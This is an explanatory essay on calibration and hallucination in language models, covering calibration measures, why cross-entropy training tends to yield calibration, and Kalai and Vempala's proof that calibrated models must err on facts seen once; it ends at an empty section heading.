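# Can a language model be both well calibrated and nearly error free?

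## What it means for a language model to be calibrated

A large language model assigns probabilities to text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude compose their answers by drawing from those probabilities. A source is calibrated if, of all the things to which it gives a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Readers who can rely on a model's calibration know how far to trust each answer, but they also want few false answers, and it is not obvious that one model can offer both. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain assumptions a calibrated model produces falsehoods at some minimum rate. Research on language models uses "calibrated" in more than one sense, and what the theorem rules out depends on which sense is meant.

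### Predicting and generating text

For mathematical purposes a language model is simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$P(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

A language model can use the same probability distribution to predict text and to generate it. It predicts by looking up which tokens are likely to come next in a text that someone else is writing, and generates by drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, appending it and repeating. Kalai and Vempala show how the results differ with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that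 composes such sentences by itself will mostly describe lunches that never took place, even though each sentence looks like the ones people write.

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust its parameters so that it gives high probability to each token in a very large corpus, given the tokens before it. The corpus has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns only what fluent text looks like. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way similar texts in the corpus continue.

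Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) names reducing hallucinations as one important goal of this stage.

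### Hallucinations and the birthday question

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact, though researchers have not settled on this definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said that their own work had done so. The distinction matters because if "I don't know" counted as a hallucination, no model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer.

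Whether a statement is false also depends on the standard used to judge it. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is wrong according to the passage but correct about the world. Other researchers call a statement a hallucination when nothing in the training data supports it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's account, assumes that the training data contain no errors. Under that assumption, any factual error is also a hallucination by the training-data standard, because correct text cannot support it.

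Birthdays avoid most of these difficulties. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

If we ignore 29 February and fix the format so that each date can be written in only one way, a question about someone's birthday has 365 possible answers, and only one is correct. The correct answer is also arbitrary, in that no pattern in the training data reveals it. Knowing a million other people's birthdays does not help with a stranger's. A model trained on flawless text should spell correctly, because spelling follows regularities, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, expect the same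 model to make up dates for people whose birthdays the text omits. Einstein's birthday appears in a training corpus many times, another person's perhaps once, in an obituary, and most people's never. When a person's birthday never appears, any date the model gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

### The weather forecaster

Calibration is usually explained with weather forecasting. Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and the same match holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of rain against the forecast probability, and for a well-calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal. Checking calibration does not require knowing the "true" probability of rain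 on a particular day, which nobody can observe.

Suppose it rains on 30 percent of the days in a year and the forecaster says "30 percent" every morning. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A colleague who says "100 percent" before every wet day and "0 percent" before every dry one is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't distinguish the two forecasters. Dawid therefore treats it as a minimal requirement, and notes that experienced forecasters generally meet it.

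Calibration is a weaker requirement than freedom from error, so it is easier to satisfy. Predicting rain without error may be impossible, but a forecaster can match frequencies by recording past forecasts and adjusting new ones. OpenAI similarly argues that calibration needs much less computation than accuracy in language models. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in that language.

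Kalai and colleagues distinguish weaker and stronger versions of calibration. A weak version requires only that the average forecast equal the overall frequency of rain. Another requires the two to match on days when the forecast exceeded some threshold. Dawid's version requires them to match at every forecast value. Kalai and colleagues' error bound uses a single threshold, so it requires less than Dawid's version.

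### Statements and answers

With a forecaster it is plain which probabilities are on trial. A language model has at least two candidates.

Generative calibration compares the probability a model gives a statement with how often that statement occurs in real text. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. Kalai and Vempala define it over the information in a text rather than over tokens, because calibration over tokens doesn't ensure that the text makes sense. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it, are naturally calibrated token by token but write mostly gibberish.

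A language model has confidence calibration if, among the answers to which it assigns a probability $q$ of being correct, a fraction $q$ are correct. This is the same property that a calibrated weather forecaster has, applied to whether an answer is correct instead of whether it rains.

A model can have either property without the other. Take a large group of strangers whose birthdays fall evenly over the year and appear nowhere in the training data, and ask three imaginary models about each of them:

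| How the model answers | Confidence it reports | Generative calibration | Confidence calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date drawn at random from all 365 | 1/365 | Yes | Yes |
| A date drawn at random from all 365 | 90 percent | Yes | No |
| 1 January, for everyone | 1/365 | No | Yes |

The model that answers "1 January" for everyone is right about one stranger in 365, which exactly matches its stated confidence. But its distribution over statements is far off, because it gives probability 1 to a sentence that is true of only one stranger in 365. All three models have the same error rate, 364 in 365.

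### Where the confidence comes from

A forecaster states their confidence as a number. There are several ways to get such a number from a language model, so someone has to decide which one to treat as the model's confidence.

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), so that token's probability can be used directly as the model's confidence. This doesn't work for free-form answers. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of its confidence that the answer is Paris.

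Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoid this problem by sampling. They draw many answers to the same question from the model's own probabilities, use another language model to group the answers by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 70 of 100 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 70 percent, and the model is calibrated if its most common answer is right for about 70 percent of the questions with that confidence. By this measure, base models from several families were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The three dates for Kalai's birthday show why sampling helps. Each looks as definite as a correct answer would, and only the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing.

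The remaining way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, asking models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Separately, they put each question to a model 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. The 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence when they gave a percentage, but for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency of the most common answer roughly equalled its accuracy. Because o1-preview was close to calibrated by one measure and overconfident by the other, a report that a model "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

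Anyone reporting calibration should also say which questions they used. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from earlier OpenAI models was wrong. This can make related models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions, because it removes many of the questions they would have answered confidently and correctly.

### Expected calibration error

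Researchers usually condense the calibration curve into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort $n$ answers by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, for instance 0 to 10 percent, 10 to 20 percent and so on. For each bin they compute the fraction of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

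$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are correct. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.65, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The result depends on how the bins are constructed, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) observes that the original definition left this ambiguous. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the accuracy is 0.71 and the average confidence is 0.78. The error falls to 0.07 because the overconfidence in one group and the underconfidence in the other partly cancel.

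This number can also get worse as accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a modern 110-layer network on a standard set of images. The modern network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

### The Brier score

A forecaster who always says "30 percent" in a climate with 30 percent rainy days has an expected calibration error of zero. The Brier score exposes such a forecaster. With $q_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the score is the mean squared difference:

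$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. An answer with confidence 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average score over the 100 answers above is 0.218. If the confidences had equaled the two groups' true accuracies, 0.75 and 0.65, the average would have been about 0.204.

The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. The squared difference has this property. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, reporting $q$ costs on average

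$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and the cost is smallest at $q = p$. The term $(q-p)^2$ penalises a wrong confidence. The term $p(1-p)$ is uncertainty that no honest report removes, and it is small only when $p$ is near 0 or 1. A forecaster therefore gains by discrimination, that is, by separating the cases that will turn out right from those that will not. In Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts, the actual forecasts scored 0.19 and a constant "30 percent" would have scored 0.42. He summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice those that the formula above gives.

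Neither expected calibration error nor the Brier score measures how often a model is wrong. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays and reports a confidence of 1/365 gets 364 of every 365 dates wrong, yet its expected calibration error is zero and its Brier score is about 0.003, which is close to perfect. The title question therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of calibration. The first question is whether a model can produce statements with probabilities that match those of real text and still produce few false ones. The second is whether a model can give each of its answers a confidence that matches how often such answers are correct and still give few wrong answers.

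## How cross-entropy training produces calibration

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually occurred. Base models often turn out to be calibrated even though pretraining never scores them on calibration. The usual explanation is that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction, and that training tends to find such corrections. This explanation is partly proven and partly conjecture.

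### The loss is lowest at the true distribution

Write $p$ for the distribution of real text and $\hat p$ for the model's distribution. The expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\ln \hat p(x)\right] = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{1}{p(x)} + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The first sum is the entropy of real text, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the true distribution. Because $\ln u \le u-1$ for every positive $u$, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $\hat p = p$, so the expected loss is lowest at the true distribution. Losses with this property are called proper, and the Brier score is another example. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, learning to predict each next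 token minimises this same loss over whole texts.

The true distribution is calibrated, so a model that reached the minimum would be calibrated too. But no trained model reaches it, because the corpus is finite, the model has a fixed number of parameters, and the optimiser finds only an approximate solution. Even the best model in a restricted family can be badly calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped probability curve to data. In its example, half the cases have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 when $x$ is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that.

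An S-shaped curve cannot follow these steps. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy rises from 0.5 at $x=0$ to about 0.8 at $x=1$. Only half of the cases with predictions between 0.5 and 0.8 have label 1, while all of the cases with higher predictions do. Logistic regression can express a constant prediction of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that prediction doesn't minimise the loss.

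### Rescaling the probable texts

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why a language model should avoid one particular kind of miscalibration. Choose a threshold $t$ and consider all the texts to which the model gives a probability above $t$. (They set $t$ to one divided by the number of plausible false texts, because their error bound needs that value.) Let $m$ be the total probability that the model gives to these texts, and $a$ the total probability that they have in real text. The gap between the two is

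$$\delta = |m - a|$$

Now multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor $s$, leave the others alone, and divide everything by $1-m+sm$ so that the probabilities again sum to 1. A real text lies above the threshold with probability $a$, so the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s) = \mathcal{L}(\hat p) - a\ln s + \ln(1-m+sm)$$

The derivative with respect to $s$ is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds} = -\frac{a}{s} + \frac{m}{1-m+sm}$$

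At $s=1$, where nothing has changed yet, this equals $m-a$, and its magnitude is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, some small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so the model is not at a local minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best factor:

$$s^* = \frac{a(1-m)}{m(1-a)}$$

Suppose a model gives the texts above the threshold a total probability of 0.9, but they make up only 0.8 of real text. Then $\delta = 0.1$ and the best factor is $s^* = (0.8 \times 0.1)/(0.9 \times 0.2) = 4/9$. Multiplying 0.9 by 4/9 gives 0.4, while the remaining texts stay at 0.1. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as in real text. The loss changes by $-0.8\ln(4/9) + \ln 0.5 \approx 0.649 - 0.693$, so it falls by about 0.044 nats.

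Pinsker's inequality implies that the best rescaling always saves at least $2\delta^2$ nats. So if no rescaling can lower the loss by more than 0.001 nats, $\delta$ is at most about 0.022. These savings are per text. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 0.044 nats in the example come to about 0.00004 nats per token, which gives training a very weak signal for correcting the error. The signal is much stronger for a one-line statement of someone's birthday.

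The calculation is exact, but it doesn't prove that $\delta$ is small in a trained model. For that, the model must be able to approximate the rescaling by changing its parameters, and training must have come close to a local minimum in that direction. Kalai and colleagues therefore say only that local optimisation "should" yield a small $\delta$ for models powerful enough to represent the rescaling.

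A small $\delta$ is also a weak requirement, since it concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have $\delta = 0$ without having learned which texts are common. An auditor can estimate $\delta$ without judging whether any statement is true, by sampling real texts and the model's own texts and comparing the fractions above the threshold.

### When no simple correction lowers the loss

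Rescaling above one threshold is one possible correction. Błasiok and colleagues prove a more general result for predictors that give each case $x$ a probability $f(x)$ that a yes-or-no label $y$ equals 1. A post-processing function $\kappa$ replaces each prediction with another, for example turning every 0.7 into 0.6. Its output depends only on the prediction.

Under any proper loss whose minimum is unique, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the label is 1 in 70 percent of the cases where it predicts 0.7, and no other number would give a lower loss for those cases. If the label is 1 in only 60 percent of them, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss.

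A neural network cannot compute every conceivable function, and real predictors are never perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth corrections $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$, where the adjustment $\eta(v)$ changes no faster than $v$ itself. For the squared loss, they define the post-processing gap, pGap, as the largest reduction that such a correction can achieve. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error:

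$$\text{smCE}(f) = \max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\right]$$

where $\eta$ again changes no faster than its input and stays between −1 and 1. This error is zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor, and unlike expected calibration error it does not depend on a choice of bins. The theorem states that

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

The left inequality is the one that matters for training. Its proof adds $\beta\eta(f(x))$ to each prediction, where $\eta$ is the function that gives the maximum and $\beta$ is that maximum. Expanding the square shows that the loss falls by $2\beta^2 - \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$ because $\eta^2$ never exceeds 1. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0.7 when the true frequency is 0.6 has a smooth calibration error of 0.1. Changing its predictions to 0.6 lowers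 the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.24, a drop of exactly $0.1^2$.

A similar theorem holds for cross-entropy, with the corrections applied to the log-odds $\ln(v/(1-v))$, which a network computes just before it converts its output to a probability. The gap is then between $2\,\text{smCE}^2$ and $4\,\text{smCE}$, where smCE is now defined analogously for the log-odds. Logistic regression fails in the earlier example because its log-odds must be a straight-line function of $x$, so it can't add the bend that would lower the loss.

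Błasiok and colleagues give reasons, which they call heuristic, to expect trained networks to have a small gap, though the theorem does not prove that they do. A few extra layers can represent a smooth correction, so if such a correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should achieve that reduction. Their proof covers an idealised procedure that minimises the squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the model's complexity. If a correction always keeps the model within the permitted family and adds at most 1 to its complexity, the resulting model has a smooth calibration error of at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. It is not known whether ordinary neural network training behaves like this procedure.

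These theorems also concern the expected loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training data. The two losses are close for language models that see each text about once, but they were far apart for the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of image classifiers care about the share of images classified correctly and often keep training while the loss on new images rises, but developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

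### From tokens to whole answers

The early evidence for language models came from multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model had to reply with a letter. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint shows that GPT-4 was also well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

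Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare concrete answers, which is easier than judging whether each is correct. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibration if the model could not see the options, because it would divide its probability among paraphrases of the same answer.

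Nakkiran and colleagues remove the paraphrase problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning, and then ask why the resulting confidence should be calibrated, a property they call semantic calibration. Suppose that when 70 percent of a model's answers to a question share a meaning, that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could lower its loss on such questions by giving less probability to every wording of its most common answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. The proof works for any rule for grouping answers, and it extends the link between calibration and post-processing from yes-or-no labels to whole texts.

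A language model has no single dial for its confidence in "Paris", so it would have to make the correction one token at a time. Let $c$ be the factor by which the correction multiplies the probability of every answer with the favourite meaning. Let $g$ be the chance that an answer will end up with that meaning, given the question and the tokens so far, including the candidate for the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability of that token is proportional to

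$$(\text{original probability}) \times \left[1 + (c-1)\,g\right]$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" 70 percent of the time, in various wordings, and otherwise "Rome". Reducing 70 percent to 60 requires $c = 9/14$, or about 0.64. If the first token is "Paris", then $g=1$ and the bracket is 0.64. If it is "Rome", $g=0$ and the bracket is 1. If it is "The", as in "The capital of France is", the model might still name either city, so $g$ is 0.7 and the bracket is 0.75. After renormalisation, "Paris" becomes less likely, "Rome" becomes more likely, and the probability of "The" is unchanged. The correction to sentences that begin with "The" comes when the model reaches the name of the city.

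The correction is therefore simple for any model that can work out $g$ as it writes, including before it has written anything. To do this, the model only needs to predict its own answers, and doesn't need to know the right one.

This result alone does not show that a trained model will be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the model to learn, but they have proved only weaker versions of this assumption. They also prove that the correction is easy to represent, though it could still be hard to learn. Their full account is therefore a conjecture, but it can be tested. It predicts calibration when a base model can forecast its own answer from the question alone, and gives no reason to expect it when the model must reason its way to an answer or when later training uses a different kind of loss.

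### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two factual datasets, including SimpleQA. They sampled 50 answers to each question, using prompts that contained five solved examples, and measured miscalibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

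Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly with a phrase or a sentence. When the same models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always correct, but its share of the 50 attempts was well below 100 percent. Reasoning raised accuracy but made the share of agreeing answers a worse estimate of it.

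A separate experiment tested the proposed cause more directly. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles of answer, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of final answers the model would give, from a school mathematics problem alone. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on could learn this distribution well. The add-on did poorly for answers with written reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so in principle a developer could predict whether a model is calibrated on a set of questions before anyone has marked its answers. But the experiment covered only 15 combinations of model and style on one set of problems, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

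Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. But comparisons between base and post-trained models usually vary the prompt format as well as the training, because researchers give base models plain text and post-trained models a chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format itself causes the miscalibration, and notes that earlier work had tested post-trained models only in that format. In one comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the chat format for two assistants derived from the base model Mistral-7B. One had learned only from example answers, with cross-entropy loss. The other had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a different loss, and was much less well calibrated.

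Studies differ on whether larger base models are better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's semantic calibration and its accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale. *BaseCal* (2026), which uses base models to correct the confidence of their post-trained versions, reports better results with larger models and attributes this to larger base models being better calibrated. These findings can all be right because the measures differ. A model answering lettered questions must also learn to connect each answer with its letter, and small models may be worse at that.

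The good results apply to questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, because the answers people usually write to such questions differ from the test's correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but only when the model was shown the answer options.

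Semantic calibration also describes only the most common answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.7 and "Rome" with probability 0.3 on a group of questions, and each answer is right that often. The most common of many sampled answers will be right 70 percent of the time, but a single sampled answer will be right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$ of the time, or 58 percent.

### Drift in long texts

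All of these tests use fairly short answers. In long texts, small errors at each token can add up, as Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They compared a model's uncertainty about the next word in real text with its uncertainty in text it had generated, expressing both as an effective number of equally likely next words. For a calibrated model, the two should be nearly equal. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the number was 23.7 on real text but rose to 61.2 in long texts it had generated. The number also rose for the other three models they tested, though for one of them only from 28.1 to 34.7.

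A model can have a low loss per word and still often generate bad text. Braverman and colleagues describe a model that writes perfectly, except that at each word of a text of length $T$ it has a $1/T$ chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. With $T = 1{,}000$, this flaw raises the loss on real text by only about 0.001 nats per word, yet about 63 percent of the texts the model generates turn into gibberish before they end.

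Braverman and colleagues correct the drift using the same mathematics as the rescaling argument. We can multiply each text's probability by $e^{\alpha f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is any numerical property of the text, and renormalise. The derivative of the loss at $\alpha = 0$ is the average of $f$ in the model's texts minus its average in real texts. If $f$ is 1 for texts above a threshold and 0 for the rest, the derivative is $m - a$, and $s$ is $e^{\alpha}$. Braverman and colleagues instead let $f$ be minus the logarithm of the model's own probability for the text. Fitting the single number $\alpha$ then removes the mismatch and lowers the loss.

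GPT-2's drift therefore means that its training missed a correction with only one parameter. This is probably because the correction is simple to write down but hard to carry out, since exact renormalisation requires a sum over every possible text. That fits the proposal by Nakkiran and colleagues that training finds only the corrections a model can compute as it writes. Looking just one word ahead takes much less computation, and Braverman and colleagues used that approximation to lower the effective number of next words by almost 20 in long texts from an older type of network. A statement of someone's birthday is only a few tokens long, so drift has little chance to build up, and the case for calibration is stronger there than for long documents.

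## Why a calibrated model makes errors on facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala prove that if pretraining produces a calibrated model, a certain share of the model's statements about arbitrary facts must be false. This share is at least roughly the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The model may state those facts correctly, but they matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing from the training data.

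### Estimating what a sample missed

A sample of ten short posts, each giving one person's birthday, might include three about Ana, two about Ben, two about Chloe, and one each about Dev, Ewa and Femi. The missing mass is the probability that the next post from the same source will give the birthday of someone not in the sample. The sample doesn't show this probability directly, because it depends on people the sample never mentions.

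The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. Here it is 3/10.

We can see why this works by setting aside each of the ten posts in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do except when the post is about Dev, Ewa or Femi, since Ana, Ben and Chloe each appear in more than one post. So three of the ten posts would introduce a new person to someone who had read the other nine, and it is reasonable to guess that the next post has about a three in ten chance of doing the same.

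Suppose the source in fact mentions Ana with probability 0.3, Ben with 0.2, Chloe with 0.1, and each of 40 other people with 0.01. The sample contains three of those 40, so the true missing mass is 37 × 0.01 = 0.37, and the estimate of 0.30 is somewhat low. An error of this size is unsurprising with only ten posts. Good showed that the estimate is nearly unbiased, as McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount before proving how far it can stray in a single sample. Kalai and Vempala use a later bound of this kind. Write $\text{sr}$ for the singleton rate, $n$ for the sample size, $U$ for the set of statements absent from the sample and $p(U)$ for the missing mass. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

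$$|\,\text{sr} - p(U)\,| \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the chance of an unlucky sample for which the bound fails. For a million posts and $\eta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.007. For ten posts it is above 2, which is no help at all. The bound holds however many facts there are and however unevenly the source mentions them, provided that the posts are independent draws.

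### Calibration as averaging

Kalai and Vempala define generative calibration for a finite set of plausible statements, which they call factoids. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a document from the source makes the statement $y$, and $\hat p(y)$ the probability that a document from the model does. Different wordings of a statement count as the same statement.

Divide the statements into groups, and replace the probability of each statement by the average over its group. If $\Pi$ is the division and $B$ is the group that contains $y$, the result is

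$$p^{\Pi}(y) = \frac{p(B)}{|B|}$$

This distribution is a coarsening of $p$. A model is calibrated if $\hat p = p^{\Pi}$ for some division $\Pi$.

Suppose four statements have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 in real text, and only the last is false. A model that keeps the first probability and averages the other three gives each of those three statements a probability of (0.3 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or 1/6. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, the model is perfectly calibrated, but one in six of the statements it generates is false.

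Calibration alone can't determine the error rate. If every statement is in its own group, the coarsening is $p$ itself, and a model that matched it would be calibrated and never state a falsehood. Putting all statements in one group makes the coarsening uniform. A model that matched this distribution would also be calibrated, but it would state mostly falsehoods if most plausible statements are false. The theorem therefore also relies on the fact that a model learns about $p$ only from a finite sample.

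Few models are exactly calibrated, so the theorem needs a measure of how far a model is from calibration. Group together the statements to which the model gives equal probability, and average $p$ over each group. The miscalibration is the total variation distance between the result and the model:

$$\text{Mis} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|\,p^{\Pi}(y) - \hat p(y)\,\right|$$

This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of statements, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the model in the example assigned the first statement a probability of 0.6 and split the remaining 0.4 equally among the others, the averages of $p$ would still be 1/2 and 1/6, and the miscalibration would be 0.1. Kalai and Vempala's theorem also holds when statements are grouped by similar rather than equal probabilities.

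Miscalibration in this sense is at least as large as the gap $\delta$ from the rescaling argument, which compares the model and source above a single threshold. So the theorem requires more of a model than a small $\delta$. The rescaling argument extends to this kind of miscalibration only if the model can represent a separate correction for every group. It is hard to check whether real models are close to calibrated in this sense because, as Kalai and Vempala concede, nobody can feasibly compute the miscalibration for many of them.

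### What the theorem assumes

In Kalai and Vempala's setting, nature first picks a source $p$ at random from the possible sources. The source produces $n$ independent training documents, and an algorithm turns them into a model, which then writes documents without any prompt. The algorithm can be anything, so a better network design or more computation doesn't avoid the result. There are four assumptions:

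1. Each document makes at most one statement.
2. The training data contain no errors, and a statement is true exactly when the source could produce it.
3. False statements far outnumber true ones. For every false statement there are at most $\rho$ true ones, where $\rho$ is a small number.
4. Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected probability in the source. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

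Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, illustrate the unusual meaning of "true" here with a model trained on documents sampled from Wikipedia. Whatever Wikipedia states counts as true, and the model hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The assumption of error-free data is unrealistic but harmless in a lower bound, since errors in the data would normally give a model more falsehoods to repeat. The limit of one statement per document may not be harmless. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts.

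The regularity assumption makes the facts arbitrary. It holds exactly if the true statements are chosen at random from a long list, and the ones the source will mention often are also chosen at random. It fails for the lunches in Kalai and Vempala's example. Once a post reports that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, every other lunch for her on that day is false, while statements about the lunches of people who posted nothing could still be true. A weaker version of the theorem covers such cases by letting the most likely unseen statement be up to $r$ times as likely as the average one, but its bound is weaker. People who eat the same lunch every day would make $r$ very large. A model could learn their habits and would then make fewer errors about them.

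### The bound

Let $H$ be the set of false statements, so that $\hat p(H)$ is the probability that a statement from the model is false. Under the four assumptions, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the choice of source and training data,

$$\hat p(H) \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \text{Mis} \;-\; \frac{3\rho}{\eta} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, and the last term accounts for the error in that estimate. The term $3\rho/\eta$ accounts for lucky guesses (unseen statements that happen to be true) and for a small side effect of averaging over groups. Both terms are small when the corpus is large and there are very many falsehoods per fact, which leaves the singleton rate minus the miscalibration. Miao and Kearns (2025) later tested this relationship by experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*.

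### Why the bound holds

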